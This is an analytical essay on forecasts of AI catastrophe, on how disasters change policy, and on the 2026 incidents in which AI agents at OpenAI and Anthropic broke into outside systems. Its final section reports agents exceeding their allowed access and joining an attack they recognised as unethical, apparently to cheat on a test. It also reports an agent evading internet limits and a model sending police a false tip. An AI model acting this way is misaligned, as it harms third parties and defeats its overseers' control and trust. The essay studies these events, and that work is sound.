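Part of the explanation is that the Delphi experts had a much lower threshold for a catastrophe, more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. According to MIT FutureTech, which published the survey's wording, they also estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a given risk over five years, so the harm didn't have to come from a single event. The scale covered ten areas of harm, and a risk that could cause several kinds was to be rated by the highest level any of them reached. Apart from deaths and financial losses, the top level included "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in", a global loss of privacy and a global breakdown of truth and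 trust. An expert who thought that AI would end privacy everywhere without killing anyone should have counted that as catastrophic.

Financial losses could add up in the same way. Saeri and colleagues set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, but raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A risk that cost $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years, even if no single loss exceeded a few million dollars.

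This distinction can get lost when other people report the results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's own summary, refers to "catastrophic outcomes". Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event" with more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A reader of the Axios article would reasonably picture 18 possible disasters, although some of the 18 risks might cause their damage over years without any single disaster.

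We don't know how much of the difference between the two surveys comes from diffuse harm, because the experts gave a single distribution for each risk without separating kinds of harm. Saeri and colleagues suspect that people find it easier to imagine catastrophic harm from security threats than from gradual social and economic change. If so, the experts may have underestimated the diffuse risks even though the scale allowed for them.

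It also matters that Saeri and colleagues report means, whereas the panel's figures are medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% but the mean is almost 11%. The difference could be large here, because the experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes are.

The format may also have pushed the estimates up. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what to expect might give each level 20 points, which is close to the highest averages in the study. A one-in-a-thousand chance is also awkward to express on this scale because it equals a tenth of a point. The levels left a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected $50 billion in losses had to choose between "severe" and "catastrophic".

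Finally, the experts were specialists in AI risk who rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters thought the panel's harm event was more likely than experts did, but that event involved 50 deaths, which is not an extreme outcome.

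Combining the 18 risks into one chance of disaster would be a mistake, because they overlap and could share causes. For instance, an AI system that helped somebody make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't estimate the overall chance and warn against inferring that it is high. Their study is much better evidence about which harms worry specialists than about the chance of a single enormous event.

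### How the wording can exclude diffuse harm

On Metaculus, people submit probabilities, which the site combines into a community forecast. On Manifold, they bet play money, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. Questions on both sites often require the harm to come from one event, partly because it would otherwise be hard to decide who was right.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires an AI system's own decisions or output to directly cause $1 billion in damage, with each death counting as $10 million. The rules exclude "cumulative damage from multiple incidents", so the rise in cybercrime losses that the panel forecasts couldn't count, however large. The rules aren't entirely consistent, because one of their examples of a qualifying incident is a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves, and those deaths would presumably happen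 separately.

Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which copies a question by the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, is stricter because all the harm must occur within three days. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths* requires that the deaths come from one incident or a clearly linked chain, and that an official body or major news organisation report that AI was a primary cause. The rules exclude most diffuse, long-term effects, but the question's creator later said that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars could be counted together over the years.

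Other questions allow more deaths to be added together. In Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, deaths over several months count together if they have the same source, such as one glitch. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, which has a threshold of at least 1 million deaths, also combines separate incidents involving different AI systems if they happen within 365 days.

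If a faulty medical AI system killed 10,000 people, one at a time, over ten years, about eight would die in any three days, so almost none of the harm would count under Carlini's question. All the deaths would count under the question about blame, provided that somebody traced them to the system. The Delphi experts, looking only five years ahead, would have to rate 5,000 deaths as "severe", one level below catastrophic. If thousands of unrelated systems caused the deaths instead, the deaths would not form the linked chain that the question about blame requires. They could still be combined under the rogue AI question, but 1,000 deaths a year is far below its threshold.

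Traders sometimes notice the problem. One on Manifold asked whether 100 deaths from AI medical errors over months or years would count towards a question about deaths from AI agents, or whether AI would have to "blow up an office building". The answer would determine whether the question covers diffuse harm, so it could change the market price even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

The table includes two more Manifold questions. The first, *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, requires the deaths to happen in less than three months. The second, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, covers systems that do more than $100 million of damage while operating in ways their developers didn't intend.

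| Harm | How concentrated it must be | Price | Traders | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion or 100 deaths | One event | 71% by 2030 | 71 | 30 October 2025 |
| More than 1,000 deaths or $1 billion | Three days | 15% by 2027 | 3 | December 2025 |
| 1,000 deaths | One incident or linked chain | 73% by 2035 | 6 | February 2026 |
| 10 million deaths | One source, over any period | 18% before 2040 | 9 | April 2025 |
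| 5% of humanity | Three months | 5% before 2030 | 7 | March 2025 |
| More than $100 million | One incident | 25% in 2026 | 26 | 9 May 2026 |

Most of these markets are so small that one confident person can set the price, which makes it hard to measure the effect of wording by comparing them. In late 2025, for instance, traders gave 45% to $1 billion of damage or 100 deaths by 2027, but only about 35% to more than 100 deaths or $100 million of damage within three days. The three-day limit might explain why the second price is lower despite the much lower financial threshold, but with only three traders, the difference could also be due to chance. All the prices predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

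Another problem with markets on human extinction is that nobody could collect the winnings from a correct bet on it. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes a market on how AI would kill everyone. The leading answer was also the most gradual, a "slow squeeze" in which AI monopolises resources, and it ranked ahead of an engineered pandemic. But as a commenter on the post points out, such markets are really polls in which people with more play money get more votes.

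In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 84 Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and none was. A disaster that AI caused without anyone realising wouldn't have counted.

By autumn 2025, 141 Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032 (*Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*). That is five times the panel's implied 16% for roughly the same period. The different financial thresholds could explain much of the gap, because another outage like CrowdStrike's would easily pass $1 billion but fall far short of the panel's $100 billion.

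Metaculus forecasters gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage before 2032. Both thresholds are higher than the panel's, and only malfunctions count, so this event should be less likely than the panel's harm event. Yet the Metaculus figure is more than twice as high. The questions' wording can't explain this gap, which exists because the two groups disagree about how dangerous the next few years will be.

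The panel's figure deserves more weight than the Metaculus forecast because it is newer and comes from a larger group that the Institute recruited. The Metaculus forecast rose from 25% to 40% as the number of forecasters grew from only 36 to 41. But the panel's figure could easily be too low. In an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and forecasters who repeat that mistake will probably also expect the first major harm event too late.

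## What makes an event change policy?

A large AI incident becomes a discrete trigger only if a government or company responds by restricting AI. For decades, political scientists have studied how events lead to such responses, mostly by looking at natural disasters and industrial accidents. They find that disasters usually attract attention but change the law much less often.

### Policy windows and focusing events

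The standard account comes from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a 1984 book by the political scientist John Kingdon. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Kingdon divides policymaking into three "streams". The problem stream contains the issues that compete for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposals already worked out, and the politics stream covers party control, interest groups and the national mood. When the three come together, they open a "policy window", a limited time in which supporters of a proposal can get it adopted.

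Suppose a blackout kills 200 people and officials blame an AI system. The blackout gives lawmakers a problem to address, but it won't lead to a licensing law for AI developers if nobody has drafted one, or if the governing party has just won an election by promising not to regulate AI. If a bill is already written and has majority support, a minor accident may be enough to get it passed.

Kingdon argued that statistics about a problem are often not enough to get officials' attention, and that problems need "a little push." The push may come from a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. He found that crises affected transport policy more than health policy. This was partly because the harm in transport is more concentrated, with the victims of a plane crash dying together while patients usually die one at a time.

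Kingdon's definition was loose, so Thomas Birkland set stricter conditions in *After Disaster* (1997). A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It causes harm or reveals possible future harm, and that harm is or could be concentrated on a definable area or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can know in advance how much attention they will get. A near miss can qualify, since it may reveal possible future harm without causing any.

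Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field. They can also mobilise interest groups, some to draw wider attention to the issue and others to contain it. But Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats reaching the agenda and becoming policy as separate steps, and many events reach the agenda without changing policy. School shootings, for example, attract enormous attention but don't often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem.

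The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 is one of the clearest cases of an event changing policy. Public outrage over the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, according to Birkland, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already highly polarised. AISafety.info calls the accident a turning point in American views of nuclear risk, so it may have been an effective warning shot despite being a weak trigger for policy change.

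A single disaster is seldom enough to change policy. DeLeo and colleagues cite research by O'Donovan, who found that opportunities for change tend to arise after people have built up experience of a problem, sometimes from disasters in neighbouring places. The Exxon Valdez spill fits this pattern, since Congress had already been arguing about oil spills for fourteen years. A new law isn't proof that anyone learned much, because many laws passed after disasters simply give more money to existing programmes.

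Chernobyl, the usual comparison for an AI disaster, had mixed effects on policy. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September, governments had adopted two international conventions, one on notifying other countries of nuclear accidents and one on helping them respond. They did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994. Italy voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and closed its plants, but France went on building reactors, and the last reactor at Chernobyl itself ran until 2000.

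After the disaster, countries quickly agreed to share information but took much longer to agree on prevention, and they drew opposite conclusions about whether to use the technology at all. Such a split would be a bigger problem for AI if the country that stopped expected its rival to carry on.

### Eight conditions for a successful warning shot

Some advocates of halting work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) have proposed eight conditions for an AI incident to produce an effective response. These conditions overlap with Birkland's but are more demanding because they concern a particular kind of policy.

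1. The event is likely enough to happen.
2. It happens early enough for governments to prevent something worse.
3. It is visceral, which means that it makes a strong impression on people.
4. It is sudden, so that society experiences it as a single moment.
5. It is unexpected, and preferably well outside what people had thought plausible.
6. People attribute it to AI.
7. It produces a backlash against further AI development rather than enthusiasm for it.
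8. A suitable policy is ready, with well-placed people to argue for it.

Severity isn't on the list, although a severe event is more likely to be visceral. The need for a ready policy is the same idea as Kingdon's policy stream, and whether a policy is ready depends more on earlier preparation than on the event itself.

If an event had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would have only a 17% chance of meeting all eight. This probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the conditions are related and some aren't strictly necessary. For instance, a sudden event is also more likely to surprise people, and society might respond to a gradual change, though that seems much harder.

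The main difference from older work on disasters is that the event must provoke a backlash. The Exxon Valdez spill made nobody want more oil spills, but a government that watches a rival's AI-controlled drones destroy a much larger force may well conclude that it needs more AI. Different audiences also react to different events. If a model copied itself, national security officials might dismiss the incident as an oddity that its developer had already fixed, but they might take a new weapon or an attack on a power grid very seriously.

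### An AI-assisted pandemic

If a terrorist used AI to make a virus that killed millions of people, the pandemic would clearly be visceral, and probably sudden and unexpected too. The likelihood of this is uncertain, since Hong and colleagues' trial tested only beginners with older models.

Attributing a new virus to AI would be much harder. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. Even if investigators proved that somebody had made the new virus, they would still have to show that AI helped, and the virus might carry no sign of it.

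The best evidence would probably be the terrorist's conversations with a chatbot, but investigators might never find them. Some developers delete conversations unless a safety filter flags them as dangerous, and a filter that failed to stop the terrorist may also have failed to flag the conversations. The terrorist could spread the questions over several accounts and models, or avoid monitored services by running a downloaded model. A developer that found the conversations would have a strong reason not to disclose them.

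Even if investigators overcame all this and the public did blame AI, the pandemic could still speed up AI development, because governments would want AI to help design vaccines and screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a scenario in which AI companies argue that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, so they must hurry to build better defences. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while developers carried on working.

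DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with Birkland's conditions and concluded that it was not a classic focusing event. It was harmful and relatively rare, but it wasn't sudden for American policymakers, since China reported the first cluster on 31 December 2019 and the United States didn't confirm a case until 20 January. It was also spread over the whole world, and health officials knew about it at least a week before most of the public did.

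The pandemic nevertheless took over the agenda. Congress passed its first COVID-19 law on emergency funding in early March 2020, two days after the bill was introduced, and the president signed it within the same two days. By mid-August it had enacted eleven laws, including one that authorised $2 trillion. But the laws paid for relief, testing and treatment, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. None was meant to change policies or institutions to prevent another pandemic.

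DeLeo and colleagues were writing less than a year after the first of these laws, while Congress was still dealing with the emergency and its members were mostly working apart, so they could not tell whether prevention would come later. By 2026, after an estimated 15 million to 35 million excess deaths worldwide, governments had still done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or make the air in buildings safer. A disaster can therefore be enormous and dominate politics for months without leading to much prevention.

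The same study found that attention depends on more than the number of victims. DeLeo and colleagues counted how often emerging diseases came up in the Congressional Record, the official record of debates, in each quarter from 1995 to 2020. About eight additional human cases of avian influenza were associated with 32% more entries, while about 1.7 million additional COVID-19 cases were associated with almost 70% more. Avian influenza never infected more than 120 people a year in the outbreak they describe, but it raised fears of a pandemic. The effect on coverage in the *New York Times* wasn't statistically significant, so Congress may have been more responsive than journalists. This gives some hope that a small AI incident could serve as a warning, although attention in Congress doesn't necessarily lead to a law.

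### A cyberattack on infrastructure

An AI-assisted attack on a power grid or water supply is in some ways a better candidate. Hackers have attacked infrastructure without much help from AI, so such an attack is plausible, and AI agents have already carried out large parts of attacks on other targets. In 2025 Anthropic disrupted a hacking campaign carried out mostly by an agent based on its Claude model.

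AI is also easier to detect in a cyberattack than in a virus. When hackers breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, they changed their code too quickly for people to have written it unaided. An AI company may recognise the attack in its own records, as Anthropic did. People might still direct their anger at a hostile state, especially if the attack came during a military crisis.

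Older attacks suggest that disruption to daily life matters more than technical skill or physical damage. In 2015 a sophisticated attack cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but it made little lasting impression outside the security community. The ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 caused no physical damage and never reached the systems that control the pipeline. But the company shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and drivers in the southeastern United States faced panic buying, higher prices and queues for petrol.

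The policy response to the Colonial Pipeline attack was quick but narrow, and Congress didn't ban ransom payments. About three weeks after the attack, the Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines, ordered major pipeline companies to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. That order is a good example of a policy triggered by a single event. President Biden signed an order on federal cybersecurity within a week of the attack, but officials had been drafting it since an earlier hack of government networks, so the attack at most sped it up.

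The new duties fell on pipeline owners. If the response to an AI-assisted attack followed the same pattern, water and electricity companies would have to improve their security, while AI developers would have no new duties. Better security could prevent a lot of harm, but it would do nothing about the risk from more capable AI.

A strong response is even less likely when people are used to the kind of harm involved. People have read about cyberattacks for years and expect them to get worse, so each one surprises them less. In July 2026 a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota, and nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved. Another such attack would change many minds only if it did unusually widespread damage or if AI did something people hadn't thought it could.

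Developers can also answer calls for restriction by arguing that defenders need the same AI abilities that attackers use. Anthropic made this argument when it disclosed the 2025 campaign. The argument is reasonable as long as defenders can keep up. If blackouts continued despite AI defences, the public might stop believing it, but the trigger would then be a series of attacks rather than the first one.

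### Do people have to be prepared?

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people learn from an event only if they are already prepared to understand it. She thinks a warning shot works when people quickly recognise it as information they already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous, and when it also points to what they should do next.

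She imagines an AI system that runs equipment in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and some have started arguing about end-of-life care. When something similar happens again, people worry less because they have heard it before.

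This is an invented case, but it describes a real difficulty. Birkland (2019) reached a similar view by studying ordinary disasters. He challenges a suggestion from his own earlier work that an event's cause is less ambiguous when the event has a definite time and place. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get such different news that they may not agree on what happened.

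Elmore's main example of a successful warning shot is her own reaction to ChatGPT. She had studied how hard it should be for a machine to use language, so when she saw one hold a conversation, she concluded that AI more capable than people would arrive in her lifetime. She soon left her job to campaign. Her prior knowledge is compatible with the condition that an event should be unexpected, because she knew what a talking machine would mean but was still surprised to see one.

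Experts can disagree about what an event means even after discussing it for years. Elmore says that AI safety researchers once agreed that an AI caught pretending to share its developers' aims would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment produced behaviour of this kind, they argued about whether it was what they had meant. A commenter on Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern, who says near misses are especially open to such disputes because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and what one person calls a warning shot another will call a minor, easily fixed bug.

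*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the same forum, is more hopeful. It argues that governments struggle to justify regulating an abstract risk, so a concrete incident may open discussion of measures that look politically impossible beforehand, such as a pause. The two essays are compatible because an incident may be necessary for some policies without being sufficient, which is roughly what Kingdon's theory predicts.

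Elmore probably overstates how much the public needs to understand. Americans didn't need to understand shipping safety to be angry about oil on a beach. An AI incident could likewise produce a law if it were as easy to see and to blame on somebody. Her argument is stronger for the event she most cares about, a limited failure that people should read as evidence of a much larger danger. Anger about that failure would more naturally lead to a rule against it than to a rule addressing the larger danger.

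### Why a disaster might not stop a race

Even developers who understood a disaster perfectly might carry on. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how this could happen in a model of two competing companies or countries. Each must decide whether to deploy human-level AI before the other does.

Let V be the value of the AI and π the chance that it works safely. If it fails, both competitors suffer a loss of D. Deployment costs I, and the competitor that comes second receives a share S of the value. The expected payoffs are:

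- First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The advantage of going first is the payoff from going first minus the payoff from going second, or (1 − 2S)πV − I. The loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both payoffs and cancels out, so the severity of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a competitor prefers to go first or second.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, I is 10, π is 80% and the second competitor gets nothing. A disaster then convinces both competitors that each would lose 500 in a catastrophe instead of 50.

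| Cost of a catastrophe to each side | Payoff from going first | Payoff from going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | −10 | 70 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |

After the disaster, both sides expect to lose by deploying, but each would lose more by letting the other go first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as D rises. A disaster can also intensify the race. If each side thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe but its rival's has only 70%, the advantage of going first rises from 75 to 120 when D rises from 50 to 500, because each wants to stop the other from deploying an AI it considers more dangerous.

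The result holds only if a catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whichever caused it, and coming second is worth much less than coming first. Most importantly, each side must assume that the other will deploy if it doesn't. In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that holds back can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has not to start one.

If neither side deploys, each gets zero in this example. When a catastrophe means a loss of 50, a mutual pause is unstable because either side can expect to gain 60 by breaking it. When the loss is 500, a side that breaks the pause can expect to lose 30, so both do better by keeping to it. A disaster of that size could therefore make an agreement to stop stable, provided that each side trusts the other to keep it, even though it would not slow a race already under way. Similarly, in a 2025 model by Abraham,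 Kavner and Moon of RAND, a US research institute, cooperation becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

A disaster could also change beliefs about π, the chance that AI is safe, and π doesn't cancel out. If both sides lowered it from 80% to 40%, the advantage of going first would fall from 70 to 30. The advantage would disappear only if π fell to 10%, so developers would have to become extremely pessimistic before they stopped for this reason alone. Still, developers would probably learn at least as much from a real AI disaster about how likely failure is as about how much harm it does, and the claim that warning shots can't deter a race is based only on the harm.

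New rules would break the cancellation if they treated the two competitors differently. Suppose the first to deploy had to pay a penalty of 350 if its AI failed. With a 20% chance of failure, the expected penalty would be 70, exactly the advantage of going first. The penalty would have to be twice D, or 1,000 in this example, to delay deployment until it was worthwhile for both sides together. Because nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes that developers put up the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. No developer could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller sum would still weaken the incentive to race. The full amount may be feasible for disasters that people would survive.

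Sharing the prize would also work. In the example, guaranteeing the second competitor about 44% of the value removes the advantage of going first. Monitoring helps for a while, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has time to be careful. But a competitor could rush at the last minute when it learns that its rival is about to finish.

A government could penalize two companies in its own country, and a disaster might give it the political support to do so. The cancellation result is therefore a better argument against relying on voluntary restraint than against warning shots in general. If the competitors are the United States and China, no government has authority over both, so they would have to agree on any penalty or sharing of the prize.

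## What followed the AI incidents of 2026?

In the second half of 2026, AI developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their own models had broken into or misused other organisations' computer systems. The known damage was small, but OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work, members of Congress proposed to ban the most advanced AI, and the White House created a task force. The year is therefore useful evidence of how much harm it takes to produce a reaction, although new models, resignations and an election campaign could have caused some of the same reactions.

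### What the incidents did

The best documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face. While OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and Redwood Research, which both study the dangers of advanced AI, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents made unauthorised contact with one another and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how to cheat on the test. OpenAI also reported limited use of four accounts on other companies' services, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

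The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were involved. For much of that time, OpenAI didn't know its models were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that the company discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that they no longer worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several warning signs, and according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in its research environment in May.

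The attack was unusually easy to attribute because OpenAI said its own models had carried it out. The company concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security. This matters for policy because a better-sealed test environment would fix a security problem but leave the models' behaviour unchanged.

The attack looked more alarming as investigators learned more about it. In late July, a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's report said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). The most worrying finding came a month later, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and had joined in anyway. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last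 one.

Outsiders still know little about the causes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such behaviour and accepts that these investigations could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

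On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests dated back to April, so the longest delay before disclosure was at least three months. Harmful code from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Since the tests were misconfigured, one could blame the people who set them up as well as the models. In September, SBS News reported another incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

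The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October did even less harm. A test model submitted 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public website, and another model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Officials processed none of the applications, and a spam filter stopped the tip before detectives saw it, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. The model sent the tip on 18 July, but Anthropic didn't find it until 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

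Anthropic's delay in reporting the visa applications is less certain. PJ Media dates 19 of the 20 to August 2025, which would make the delay about fourteen months. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), citing the *New York Times*, dates all of them to between May and August 2026.

Anthropic found most of its October cases in a review of its records that began in July and later widened to include less serious events. It had found nothing else as severe as the breaches it disclosed in the summer. People who followed the news would have seen one incident after another that autumn, partly because Anthropic was looking harder for them.

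### The strictest measure came first

The main responses, together with two government measures that came before the July attack, were:

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on government review of models before release | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Directive against foreign access to two Anthropic models | Binding |
| July | "Pacing the Frontier" open letter | None |
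| August and September | Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic | Company decisions |
| 23 and 24 September | US bills to ban superintelligence | Still in committee in November |
| 29 September | White House accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| 30 September | FTC confirms an investigation | Investigation only |
| 9 October | Demand that developers report incidents | "Not optional", but no stated penalty |
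| 3 December | First deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |

The only measure in the table that legally restricted an AI model came a month before the attack on Hugging Face. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

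The government cited its national security powers, but its letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials knew of a way around the model's safeguards. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) also reported that officials had found ways to bypass them. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and thought it unimpressive because it had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

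If that account is right, a demonstration that harmed nobody led to the strictest measure of the year. The demonstration would count as a discrete trigger, but not as an AI incident. The breaches of the three organisations had begun in April, but they can't easily explain the directive because Anthropic only started reviewing its records in July.

The administration had begun to change its approach before the directive. Its order of 2 June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats this as a major change. Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*, points out that the process was voluntary. The July attack came later, so it can't explain why the White House first became interested in overseeing AI, though it could explain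 some of what the White House did next.

### Why the companies paused

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the pause alongside changes that followed the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI had another reason for caution. On 7 August, it said it couldn't rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of ability in its safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. That concern might have led OpenAI to pause training even without the attack.

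Anthropic's steps were more closely connected to its own incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, it said it had halted external tests of its models' hacking ability, the kind of test in which the breaches had occurred. It had also paused some riskier training for several weeks.

The next OpenAI pause is easier to explain. On 20 September, an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, the company had said it would also pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On either account, an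 incident that caused little damage, as far as is known, led a company to stop valuable work, making it a good example of a discrete trigger.

However, OpenAI itself decided how much to pause and for how long. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had better safeguards, and no outside body had to agree. It also shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI might well have made that decision even if there had been no incidents that year.

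### Letters, resignations and new models

The incidents' effect on public calls to slow down is the hardest to isolate. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, but the timing is weak evidence that the attack prompted it. Open letters take time to draft and sign, and OpenAI didn't announce its role in the attack until 21 July.

Too much happened in early September to attribute the political mood to any one cause. On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model with "critical" hacking ability, and it began releasing the model two days later. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. On 9 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation, and Anthropic disclosed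 another hacking incident. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. That is a reason to slow down based on what AI can do, and it would apply even if no agent had attacked anyone. A company that lobbies for national rules may sincerely want them, but it may also hope to influence what they require.

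These causes partly overlap, because the incidents were themselves evidence of new capabilities. Weaker agents couldn't have broken into Hugging Face. An incident can make a known ability more vivid or show that it is greater than people thought. In either case, it would be a mistake to attribute the response entirely to the incident, since the next capable model might have provoked it anyway.

### Bills to ban superintelligence

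On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Representative Greg Casar introduced a companion bill in the House the next day. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the House bill would pause the development of AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. It would also ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

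These measures are much stricter than anything the White House has proposed, but there is little evidence that the incidents caused them. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports that Sanders had been calling for action against AI companies since the previous year. He first proposed halting the construction of data centres, and later introduced a bill to give the public half ownership of American AI companies.

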